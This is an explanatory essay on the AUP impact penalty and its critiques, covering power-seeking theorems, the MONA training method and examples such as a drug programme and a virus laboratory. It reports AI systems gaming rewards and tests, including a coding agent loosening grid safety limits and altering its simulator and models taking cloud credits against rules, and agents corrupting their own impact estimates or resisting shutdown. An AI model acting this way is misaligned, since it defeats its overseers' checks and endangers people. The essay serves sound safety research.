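Another objection concerns the denominator, V(s) − Q(s, ∅). A reader of Turner's post noticed that if the best action available now is far better than doing nothing, the denominator is large and makes every other gain look small.

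Suppose an action would raise the agent's attainable utility by 0.1. If the cost of inaction is also 0.1, the penalty is λ. Now suppose the agent first arranges for a larger opportunity, worth 1, to expire at that moment unless the agent acts to keep it. The cost of inaction is now 1, so the penalty for the original action falls to 0.1 × λ. The agent takes the original action and lets the larger opportunity expire. In the reader's example, an agent gives up its ability to colonize distant galaxies to gain total control of the Milky Way, a sacrifice that does nothing to protect the people living there.

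Turner replied that designers could limit the reward to between 0 and 1, which rules out enormous opportunities, and that a reasonable plan would probably earn at least a fifth of the maximum. The gap between reasonable plans and catastrophic ones has to remain large enough. He conceded that he didn't know what would happen if the expected reward from reasonable plans was very low. He also accepted that the denominator was the only fix that didn't follow from his basic idea. He chose it because he wanted a scale that made sense in many situations and that an agent couldn't easily manipulate.

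### Is there a clean formula?

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the gap between measured and actual power the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He compared it to the easier part of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing its task. Designers can avoid some forms of wireheading without describing everything people value, by having the agent judge future outcomes by its current goal. Turner hoped that a better formula would also solve the problem with power.

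He had some grounds for hope, since critics had declared AUP doomed several times and he had usually found a change that met the objection. He said he'd be surprised if this problem were the one that couldn't be solved. Armstrong expected the opposite, because people kept announcing impact penalties that worked and he kept finding ways to break them. He said he'd be surprised if this one held.

Armstrong found it harder than usual to construct a counterexample to AUP, and he hadn't expected the limit on *losing* power to hold. He counted both as mild points in AUP's favour, though he still expected it to fail for superintelligent agents. For ambitious tasks, however, a working limit on gaining power would have been more useful. The catastrophic convergence conjecture gives a reason to limit gains, while the penalty for losses nearly ruled out the cure in the disease example.

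Turner became less confident too. He came to think it somewhat more likely than not that the self-restriction problem has no clean solution, though he added that he hadn't yet thought very hard about it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument. A perfect planner in a world it can predict completely already knows everything it will achieve, including any takeover, so carrying out its plan never raises its own estimate of what it can do. Turner agreed, and said this made him more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of "don't gain power". It wasn't obvious what the gain should be compared with, since in a sense the agent had the power all along.

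Three years later, Naiff and Goel still listed the second agent as an unsolved problem and proposed no fix. They also described a more direct way for an agent to keep the penalty low. The agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world, so it has an incentive to corrupt that model until the calculated impact is small. They think this incentive is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a falsely low result would leave the agent free to pursue its goal in the real world.

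They suggest instead training a model on people's ratings of how large an impact various actions have, perhaps as a separate classifier that checks what the agent does. People could then rate "builds a machine that seizes the laboratories" as a large impact without having to define a second agent. But Naiff and Goel warn that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and they call for studies of how often that happens.

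## Can an agent achieve an ambitious goal without becoming more able to achieve it?

A penalty that closes these loopholes by catching every gain in power may also stop legitimate work. In a later comment on *Towards a new impact measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, Turner described an agent that pursues a goal while penalizing itself for becoming more able to pursue it. When he put the same idea to Rohin Shah, Shah said he didn't know what it meant, and asked what it would be to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to optimize for curing cancer.

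Shah thought that keeping an agent's power low would probably work, but he objected to the own-goal penalty, which measures power by the agent's ability to do its assigned task.

### Why planning raises the penalty

Shah argued that optimizing for something means acting over a period of time to increase it as much as possible. Becoming more able to optimize for it means acting now so that later actions can increase it further. Nearly every step of a plan does that. The only exceptions are steps that bring an immediate reward, and Shah thought an agent limited to those would be useless.

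The definitions of value give the same result. An action's advantage over doing nothing has two parts:

**advantage of a = [R(s, a) − R(s, ∅)] + γ × [V(after a) − V(after ∅)]**

The first bracket is the extra reward the agent gets now. The second is the extra reward it can expect later, which is what the own-goal penalty applies to. An agent that grows tumour cells in a dish gets no reward for the cells themselves, so its first bracket is zero. Its only reason to grow them is that they make a cure more likely, and the penalty applies to that gain.

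Krakovna suspected that this conflict would make the agent useless, because it would do nothing at a high λ and simply maximize its reward at a low λ.

The disease example shows how that could happen. Plan A, giving doctors a formula, earns 0.9, and plan B, seizing the laboratories, earns 1.0. Suppose the reward arrives one step after the agent acts, when the patients recover, and an agent that does nothing loses the chance to carry out either plan. Without discounting, plan A raises the agent's expected future reward by 0.9 and plan B by 1.0. The scaling term in Turner's last formula is 1 here, so the adjusted scores are 0.9 − 0.9λ and 1.0 − 1.0λ.

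Each score is the plan's reward multiplied by 1 − λ, so the penalty can't change which plan comes first. The agent seizes the laboratories when λ is below 1 and does nothing when it is above 1. With the increase-only penalty on auxiliary goals, the agent instead chose plan A at any λ between about 0.08 and 90. The own-goal penalty may have more effect on the agent's choice when plans are longer, because the agent might find a slow route on which each step raises the best result it can reach by less.

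Turner came to accept part of the criticism. A reader described a paperclip robot whose first useful act is to move its arm towards some wire. Turner replied that the robot adds up its rewards over time, so it can take an unrewarded step to earn a later reward. But he agreed that his formula might penalize the step heavily, and he called it weird to penalize an agent for moving towards its objective. By then he preferred a penalty on average gains across many goals.

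### The factory manager

Turner still thought the idea behind the formula was natural. Suppose Shah manages a factory, and Turner tells him to make a lot of paperclips this month but threatens to fire him if he expands capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah can obey and still plan ahead to prevent problems, as long as the factory ends up no more productive than it was at the start.

Shah answered that the order made sense to him only because Turner had named two forbidden things that he understood. Without that list, he couldn't tell which actions it would forbid. He asked whether he could repair a broken machine, buy another factory, or force the workers to stay longer. He also asked whether he could use propaganda to get other people to hand over paperclips, or buy steel from a different source to reduce defective clips.

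Turner's story and his formula treat repairs differently. If a machine breaks on the tenth of the month and the manager mends it, the factory is no more productive than it was on the first, so Turner's order allows the repair. But his formula compares the repair with doing nothing, which would leave the machine broken, so it counts the repair as a gain, just as it would count buying a new machine.

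The own-goal penalty is also the same for the better steel supplier and the talent for propaganda if each brings in 1,000 extra clips, even though the talent for propaganda is much closer to what people mean by power. Auxiliary goals could distinguish them, because propaganda would help with almost any goal that depends on other people, while a better steel supplier helps mainly with things made of steel.

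Turner called these good questions and said he would either answer them in a later post or explain why he had come to agree with Shah. He later compared the agent to a walker who stands 1,050 feet above sea level and may only walk on ground between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The agent should use the resources it has without gaining many more. Like the walker, who can climb a little, it would have some room to gain power, so it could mend a machine or change its steel supplier. Turner admitted that his equations didn't fully capture the idea.

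Despite his doubts about a clean formula, he thought in the 2021 AXRP interview that it might be possible to find a measure that penalizes an agent for becoming enormously better at its main goal, but not for making widgets. For a paperclip factory, designers could perhaps set the upper limit a little above current output. It is much harder to know where to set it for a cure that nobody has found yet.

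### A drug programme, step by step

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to develop a drug, and the agent receives reward as patients recover. The table below compares the own-goal penalty with an increase-only penalty on auxiliary goals that describe general means, such as holding computing power or staying switched on. Nobody has run this experiment, so the entries are derived from the penalties' definitions.

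| Step | Whose ability grows | Auxiliary-goal penalty | Own-goal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading research | Mostly the agent's | Small for facts about one disease, larger for general chemistry | Yes |
| Running experiments | The agent's, and the hospital's if it sees the results | Small on a borrowed bench, large if the agent gains its own laboratory | Yes |
| Raising money | That of whoever holds the money | Large if the agent holds it, small if the hospital does | Yes, in both cases |
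| Clinical trials | The doctors' and regulators' | Small if they run the trials | Yes |
| Manufacture | The manufacturer's | Small, unless the agent controls the factory | Yes |

The own-goal penalty applies at every step because it counts anything that makes recovery more likely, whoever causes it. If the hospital receives a grant and buys the equipment itself, the agent has no more money than before, but it is still penalized because it can expect more patients to recover. Even the handover raises the penalty, since the patients recover afterwards.

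Designers could avoid the penalty on the handover by giving the agent its whole reward when it delivers the formula. But someone would then have to judge the formula before the trials, so the agent could earn the reward with any formula that looked good at that point.

The auxiliary-goal penalty restricts this programme much less, provided that people hold the money, run the trials and own the factory. In effect, it favours having the agent supply ideas while people supply the means to carry them out. This is slower, since a hospital committee may take weeks to approve a purchase that an agent with its own account could make in a second. The reward for a faster cure therefore always gives the agent a reason to acquire those means itself.

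The penalties also depend on timing, as they did with the unguarded laboratories. An agent that doesn't read a textbook today can usually read it tomorrow, so the measured gain from reading it now is small. If the agent applies for a grant an hour before the deadline, the measured gain is much larger, because doing nothing would lose the money for good. The agent could end up equally well equipped in both cases and still receive very different penalties. Turner's last version of the own-goal penalty no longer favors patient work in this way, because it penalizes the best available step by about λ however small the gain.

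Under the absolute version of AUP, spending the grant would also add a penalty, because the agent could no longer use the money for anything else. Much of a drug programme is irreversible in this way, since nobody can recover the money spent on a failed trial or take back a published formula.

### Letting people supply the foresight

Hubinger had said that the safety of the own-goal penalty depended on short-sighted optimization being safe, while Shah worried that such optimization would be useless. Shah later helped develop a training method that addresses part of both problems.

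In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, adds a reward for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. In a drug programme, the overseer could reward the agent for growing the tumour cells because the experiment looks promising. The agent would then work on a long project without being trained to seek the distant reward.

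In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which were trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards had a lower measured score but wrote better code, because it was not rewarded for writing tests that made the coding step easier.

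The overseer has to judge each step by whether it seems like a good idea, not by how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested judging by results in a task where an agent summarizes loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, even though nationality would help to predict the right decision. When they rewarded each summary according to the loan decision a fixed model made from it, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. An overseer of drug research would also have to score each experiment before knowing its result, although the agent could use the result to choose its next step.

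Hubinger's condition still applies, because MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still cheat by writing code that recognized the tests and printed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. A complete drug formula may be too large a step, since an overseer can't tell from the formula alone what the drug will do to patients.

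An agent trained with this method would also miss some discoveries. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could still produce agents with superhuman abilities, but not strategies whose value people can't foresee. If the only route to a cure looks like a mistake to every expert, an agent trained this way would be unlikely to take it.

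MONA relies on an overseer's approval rather than a measure of power. The overseer could approve the purchase of a large computing cluster, which a power penalty might forbid, or refuse a harmless experiment that seemed pointless. MONA addresses Shah's question by having the overseer do the planning. The agent can become better at curing cancer as long as people understand and approve each step that makes it better.

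### Products, lasting control and power itself

How much power an agent needs to achieve an ambitious goal depends heavily on what has to happen after it finishes, so two tasks involving the same disease can require very different amounts of power.

An agent asked to find a drug, prove a theorem or design a better battery can hand over the result and stop. It may need resources while it works, but it doesn't need to keep them, and people decide what to do with the result. A power penalty looks most promising for goals like these.

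If the task is to keep the disease under control for the next 50 years, there is no such moment. The pathogen mutates, drugs stop working and outbreaks appear in new places. Somebody has to keep watching and responding, and if that is the agent, it needs lasting access to laboratories and hospital records. Running a national electricity grid is the same kind of task.

Designers could give the agent that access at the beginning. The agent would then keep it by doing nothing, so a stepwise penalty would apply only to further gains. This fits Turner's picture of an agent that uses the resources it has. But the penalty would not help designers decide whether granting that access was safe. The agent would also face Shah's repair problem repeatedly. Whenever a new variant of the pathogen made the agent's methods less effective, restoring their effectiveness would count as a gain compared with doing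 nothing.

To make sure that nobody ever releases an engineered pathogen, an agent has to be able to stop people who don't want to stop. The same is true of preventing others from building dangerous AI. Both goals require this power by definition, so an agent cannot achieve them without it.

This is why Turner conceded that it makes little sense to speak of a low-impact *singleton*, a single agent that keeps the whole future safe. He hoped to get useful work out of weaker agents, partly because even an imperfect reward contains some information about what people want. For example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips will at least make some. People can also switch off an agent that hasn't gained power over them.

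In an April 2019 discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that if AUP made an AI safe only by preventing catastrophes, the AI might still do a lot of lesser damage. He therefore thought people couldn't safely use it for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget, and would have to save it for work that reduced the risk of human extinction, where some damage might be worth accepting.

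Together with Turner's concession, this leaves a narrow set of uses. The most direct ways to reduce extinction risk, such as stopping other people's AI, require the most power. Developing a cure fits more easily within these limits, because its benefits could outweigh a good deal of ordinary damage and the work can still end in a product.

Turner had suggested an indirect route in 2018. A low-impact AI that only answered technical questions might help researchers solve the rest of the alignment problem, and people could then build more capable systems with better goals. This would replace a goal about power with a series of things for the AI to produce. Turner recognized that people's use of the answers wouldn't be low-impact.

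One reader doubted that such help would be enough. He expected people to want AI systems that design and enforce agreements on dangerous technologies, negotiate with rivals and improve institutions while the world changes faster and faster. He didn't see why the terrible outcomes would then involve more impact than the intended ones. Turner replied that if each agent could change the world only to a limited extent, events might at least slow down. An agent under a power penalty could design an agreement and hand it over like a drug formula, but it couldn't enforce the agreement that way.

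### Can a measure be neutral, safe and useful?

Shah's question about cancer is part of a broader doubt. In March 2019 he argued that an impact measure can hardly be objective (independent of human values) and safe enough to prevent every catastrophe while still leaving the AI able to do useful things. He thought that researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and would eventually have to face the resulting loss of usefulness.

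If an agent doesn't have to be useful, designers can easily keep its actions from causing a catastrophe without any knowledge of human values. Suppose the most reward the agent can earn is 1, and every action except doing nothing brings a penalty of 2. The agent will always do nothing, because any other action would lose more than it could earn.

Shah used the game of Go to explain why it is hard to make an agent both useful and safe with a measure that ignores human values. Building a program that beats people at Go changes very little in the physical world. If people had cared enormously about never losing to a machine, that small change would have been a catastrophe, and a value-neutral measure would have missed it. A measure strict enough to stop every change that somebody might hate would also stop most of the changes people want.

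He also suspected, without much confidence, that in practice AUP would either prevent an agent from designing a robot to care for elderly people or, if designers relaxed it enough to allow the design, would permit a catastrophe with some other goal. He thought this partly because people might learn enough from the design to build a dangerous AI. The same worry applies to a drug formula, since a product the agent hands over can teach people things that nobody asked for.

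Turner answered that critics had found only particular methods that the penalty ruled out, and hadn't yet found a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. He also warned against claims about every possible measure, because it is hard to tell "this can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". Shah accepted that he had no proof, but wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain why his argument didn't apply to it.

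Turner's other reply was that an AUP agent would learn something about people's wishes from their reactions. People who dislike what the agent is doing can switch it off, which would destroy its ability to achieve anything. The absolute penalty counts that loss, so the agent has a reason to avoid plans that would lead people to switch it off.

Shah liked this but thought it gave up part of the original claim. The more an agent depends on people's approval, the less neutral its penalty is. Approval also can't authorize everything people want. If an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, the agent would know that people wanted the asteroid stopped, but the penalty might still prevent the agent from gaining the means to stop it.

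*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for AI systems whose designers got the reward wrong. Limiting a system's capabilities reduces the risk of catastrophe but also limits how much value the system can produce. How to avoid losing that value remains an open problem. One approach the paper suggests is for the system to keep learning people's preferences while it works, instead of relying on a reward fixed at the start.

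Krakovna was also willing to give up neutrality, which she didn't consider very important. In the 2019 discussion, she worried that random auxiliary goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so penalties would reflect things nobody cares about. She thought it might be impossible to design a measure that was both useful and truly neutral. She judged a measure by whether designing it would be easier than teaching an AI everything people value.

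By that standard, designers could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and hope that the penalty generalizes to the rest. They could also use a method that infers preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. In the disease example, designers could see that "patients alive" was a bad auxiliary goal without a full account of human values, as long as they knew that the cure was supposed to keep patients alive.

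## Can an agent do great harm without gaining power?

A power penalty protects people from an unaligned agent only if the agent has to gain power to do them serious harm. This premise comes from the strong version of Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which makes an exception only for evil goals. The case for it combines an argument about human values with theorems about optimal agents.

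### Why a wrong goal might be survivable

Turner thinks that people who keep their power can tolerate an AI whose goal is somewhat wrong, because human values aren't very delicate. He contrasts people with an imaginary agent that values only universes where nobody ever ties a shoe, so a single tied shoe, at any place or time, ruins everything it could want. Much of what people care about adds up across places and times, so a bad event in one city doesn't stop them from making life better in another. Turner argues that if human values were as delicate as the imaginary agent's, learning about some particular event in the distant past could partly ruin the whole universe for us forever, which he finds unrealistic.

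One reader found it quite realistic and gave the example of the Holocaust, which people regret enormously even though they still think the future is worth improving. Turner's main point holds, since people who keep their power can still improve the future. But he defines a catastrophe as the destruction of people's ability to get what they want, so if an agent caused terrible suffering but left the survivors in charge, that might not count as a catastrophe.

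### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, most goals favour keeping options open. To see what "most" means, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places, and its reward depends only on which of these three endings it reaches. Three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the endings in six ways, each representing a different goal. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so avoiding shutdown is the best policy for the other four. With 1,000 possible endings, only one of which is shutdown, avoiding shutdown would be the best policy for 99.9% of such goals.

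The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most goals, even though most of them are very different from the game's real score.

The theorems assume a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that acts optimally. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care enough about the distant future. And "most" means most reorderings of the rewards, all weighted equally, although designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones.

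Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only that the agent's decision-making be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can direct it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of the possible settings leads to power-seeking.

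However, these theorems show only that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power. They don't prove the claim that the penalty relies on, which is that only agents with such a reason cause catastrophes. Similarly, proving that most drivers speed wouldn't prove that speeding causes every fatal crash. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents tend to take power from others. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

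### Would many agents seek that much power?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems show even that agents will seek dangerous amounts of power. He points out that an agent may not pursue power that would be useful for a goal, because it has other values too. For example, he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad finds no detailed argument that these lead to a takeover. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

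Thorstad also objects to predicting what agents will do by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland for 80% of the orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should go there. If real agents would do this, designers have an easy fix for power-seeking. If they wouldn't, because Dreamland is much like being switched off, then the number of states is weak evidence of what agents will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown fails too.

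This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast, since the number of states depends partly on how someone describes the world. It weakens the informal argument for power-seeking less, because that argument doesn't depend on counting states. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from either shutdown or Dreamland, because neither contains any paperclips.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, addresses the informal argument. He accepts that AI systems will probably have slightly wrong goals, but argues that an agent that valued green tea a little too highly would have no reason to disempower humanity. To have a reason, it would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that loss. Turner and Thorstad agree that a slightly wrong goal needn't be disastrous, Turner because people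 could recover and Thorstad because such an agent wouldn't attempt a takeover.

One of Thorstad's examples comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to test millions of compounds. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would consider this, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that systems with this much moral understanding are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

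Turner had already answered a similar point in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, because it chooses plans by how well they serve its objective. The test of forbidden shortcuts somewhat supports this, since language models sometimes took cloud credits or other resources against rules they could probably have explained. But taking another team's credits is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, so this evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

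Tarsney replies to part of Thorstad's critique. He finds that power, under several definitions, is useful for many goals. He expects that usefulness to predict an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. He doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI systems.

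If Thorstad is right, a power penalty is less necessary than Turner supposed but just as effective. The penalty would have a more serious problem if an agent could cause a catastrophe without gaining power.

### A theorem about catastrophe without power

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* offers a different theoretical reason to worry about very capable agents. In its model, a designer gives an agent a fixed objective that only approximates what the designer wants. The objective scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and finds the policy with the highest score.

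An outcome counts as catastrophic if the designer would value it below some threshold. The threshold is set low enough that the outcome isn't catastrophic if the agent knows nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there, but high enough that it is catastrophic if a superintelligent robot maximizes an arbitrary objective and rearranges the world to suit that objective. Under these conditions, the danger comes from competence, because an agent acting at random wouldn't do much damage.

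The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective has to contain. In typical cases, it is roughly:

**bits needed ≥ (threshold × bits needed to identify one safe outcome) / attainability**

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Dividing by it matters because any single safe outcome might turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to describe many. With a threshold of 0.5, 1,000 bits for each safe outcome and an attainability of one in a million, the designer needs about 500 million bits. The paper's estimate for a coding agent is far larger. Each outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to describe, and the designer might need millions or billions of these records.

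The theorem assumes that knowing how much the designer values one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes that the designer values equally, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are much more regular, so the bound may well exaggerate the problem. The paper argues that generalizing across outcomes is unlikely to overcome the problem, but leaves a fuller treatment to future work.

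Power doesn't appear in the definition of catastrophe or in the proof, so the theorem neither confirms nor refutes Turner's conjecture. The paper does describe a way to get a terrible outcome without a takeover. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

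The agent gains no money, machines or authority by doing this, so an increase-only penalty on auxiliary goals such as "hold computing power" would be close to zero. The own-goal penalty would apply to the looser limits, since they raise the reward the agent can expect, but it would also apply to an improvement that prevented outages safely.

Drawing on the power-seeking theorems, Turner said in his AXRP interview that maximizing an objective seemed to him the wrong way to get the alignment properties people want from a very capable agent. If he is right, adding a penalty to an objective would patch an approach that designers should avoid.

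### A virus that escapes

Krakovna wasn't convinced by the conjecture because several global disasters people already worry about, such as pandemics and accidental nuclear war, don't depend on anyone taking over the world. She imagined an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory and earns reward for each one. If it accidentally lets a virus escape, the resulting pandemic could kill most of humanity. The own-goal penalty applies only when the system gets better at designing viruses, so it penalizes reading a biology textbook but not causing the pandemic.

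Turner's conjecture is only about an agent's *best* policy, so an accident can refute it only if that policy causes the accident. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for new viruses, decontamination takes 5% of its working time, and the laboratory is automated enough to keep running during a pandemic. The agent's best policy is then to skip decontamination, even if this causes an outbreak. The agent isn't evil and gains no power from the outbreak, so this looks like a counterexample to the strong version of the conjecture.

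The example assumes that the pandemic wouldn't harm the agent. In practice, a pandemic could interrupt the laboratory's electricity and supplies, which would give the agent a reason to prevent it. Turner made a related argument that a smart enough system would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would realize that breaking them gets it into trouble. Similarly, the operators could switch off an agent they caught skipping decontamination. This threat deters only harm that people can detect in time, and they might not learn about the missed decontamination until patients reached a hospital.

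Krakovna used SafeLife to make the same objection. If green patterns were all she cared about and she couldn't make new ones, an agent that destroyed them would ruin her ability to get what she wanted. That is a catastrophe by Turner's definition, and the agent wouldn't have to seek power to cause it. Turner replied that the conjecture applies only to the real world and other complex environments with many agents, and that it likewise doesn't predict that the best tic-tac-toe player will take over the world. This limit is reasonable and answers the SafeLife example, but it doesn't answer the example of a virus laboratory, which is part of the real world.

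### Counting losses again

A pandemic would probably make many auxiliary goals harder to achieve, so a penalty that counted losses could discourage the agent from causing one. But it would also count losses that people want.

Suppose the agent in the virus laboratory has the three auxiliary goals from the disease example. A pandemic lowers the attainable utility of "stay switched on" from 0.50 to 0.30, because power stations lose their staff, and that of "hold computing power" from 0.20 to 0.10. The goal "pathogen exists" refers to a different pathogen, so its value doesn't change. These invented numbers give the following penalties:

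| Event | Increase-only penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors use the agent's formula to wipe out a pathogen | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| An escaped virus causes a pandemic | 0 | 0.30 |

Both versions penalize the cure more than the pandemic. The absolute penalty might still be usable if the pandemic were certain. If skipping decontamination adds 0.05 to the agent's reward, a λ above 0.05/0.30 (about 0.17) is enough to stop the agent from skipping it. The agent in the disease example delivers the cure when λ is between about 0.26 and 1.11, so any value in that range would result in both decontamination and the cure.

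Accidents are rarely certain, though, and attainable utilities are expected values. If skipping decontamination has a 1% chance of causing the pandemic, the penalty for skipping it is only 0.003, and λ has to be above about 17 to stop the agent from doing so. At that setting, the agent in the disease example does nothing. Separate weights for gains and losses wouldn't help, because nearly all of the cure's penalty also comes from a loss.

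Designers could penalize gains only in general means, such as computing power, and losses only in the ability to achieve a goal people value, such as "people are healthy". Suppose the pandemic would lower the attainable utility of that goal from 0.90 to 0.20. A 1% chance of a pandemic then adds a penalty of 0.007, so a λ above about 7 makes the agent decontaminate. The penalty for the cure is 0.01, so the agent still delivers it at any λ below 90. This solves the example, but only because the designers knew which losses mattered. Impact penalties were supposed to spare them from listing everything that should stay the same.

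### Discoveries that are dangerous in themselves

Sometimes the danger lies in what people do with an agent's work. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on, while they were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

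The companies haven't published their methods, but an earlier case is public. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects any system in use.

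Neither account describes a model gaining money, machines or authority. Like the agent that sends doctors a drug formula, the model gives people information and they decide what to do with it. A power penalty would have trouble distinguishing the two cases, although a method for breaking encryption could do enormous damage if misused.

The penalty might count the discovery itself as a gain in power, because a model that could use the attack to break into other computers would be better at achieving many goals. But if the model had no internet access, or lost the knowledge when its session ended, the measured gain would be close to zero, even though the attack would be just as useful to a criminal who obtained a copy.

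Stopping the model from finding weaknesses wouldn't clearly make people safer either. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding them early gives defenders time to act, and they plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. These measures control who can use the knowledge, which a penalty on the model's own power doesn't do.

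### Harm from many agents

Harm can also build up gradually across many systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a future in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's money and attention, much as Facebook's algorithms already do. The systems become difficult or impossible to remove, and humanity effectively loses control of the future. Turner thinks the scenario is too specific to come true in detail. But in a future like it, each system might gain only a little power, so a penalty calculated separately for each one could stay low throughout.

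## Whose power should count?

AUP measures the agent's abilities in the hope that people will keep theirs. When Turner introduced it in 2018, he considered measuring human abilities directly, but he thought that this would be complicated and that measuring the agent's own abilities led to better behavior.

The choice relies on people being able to correct the agent. Turner and colleagues describe correction as a game with many rounds, in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and rewrite the reward. An agent that has kept its options open is still useful in the next round.

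On AXRP, Turner conceded that the robot's abilities don't always reflect how much people benefit from them. A robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, which does nothing for the owner. The argument also applies only to people who can correct the robot. If a company runs an agent that develops drugs, patients can't give the agent a new goal the way the company can.

### Shah's four steps

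Rohin Shah set out the gap between the agent's power and people's power in four steps, while discussing the own-goal penalty:

1. An event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can achieve their goals.
2. To prevent a catastrophe by penalizing impact, designers therefore have to penalize the AI for changing what people can achieve.
3. The AI's goal differs from people's goals, since otherwise nobody would need the penalty.
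4. The own-goal penalty limits how well the AI can achieve the AI's goal. Why should that keep people able to achieve theirs?

Shah offered one possible answer, which is that people are safe if the penalty keeps the AI's power low and if an AI with little power leaves everyone else about as capable as they would have been without it. He doubted the first condition would hold unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing. Auxiliary goals that describe general means make the first condition more plausible, but they don't help with the second, which fails if, for example, a laboratory's agent lets a virus escape.

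The answer also treats people as a single group, but an agent can stay weak and still make one person far more powerful than everyone else.

### Penalizing changes in human power

The obvious alternative is to measure human power directly. An invented example with two patients and the agent's owner illustrates this. In plan A, as before, the agent gives the formula to doctors, who treat everyone. In plan D, the agent gives the formula only to its owner, who decides who gets the drug. The table counts the goals each person could achieve if they tried.

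| | Each patient | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 8 |
| Plan A: doctors get the formula | 8 | 8 |
| Plan D: the owner controls the drug | 2 for certain, 6 more with a 50% chance | 64 |

A penalty on any change in human power would be 12 for plan A, which cures both patients, because each gains six goals. The penalty would be only 4 if the agent killed them instead, because each would lose two goals.

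Shah made this objection in 2018, saying that an AI with such a penalty would never help people do anything. He expected AUP to have the same problem to the extent that the AI's abilities stand in for people's. This is a problem for the argument about ambitious tasks. AUP can allow a cure because the patients gain a great deal of power while the agent gains almost none, so the argument depends on the agent's abilities being an inaccurate stand-in for people's. Turner replied that people's approval would matter here too, since they would leave a helpful agent running.

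Penalizing only losses of human power solves the problem of the cure, since neither patient loses power under plan A. But the patients don't lose power under plan D either. Each can expect to achieve five goals instead of two, and the owner goes from 8 to 64, so the penalty is zero.

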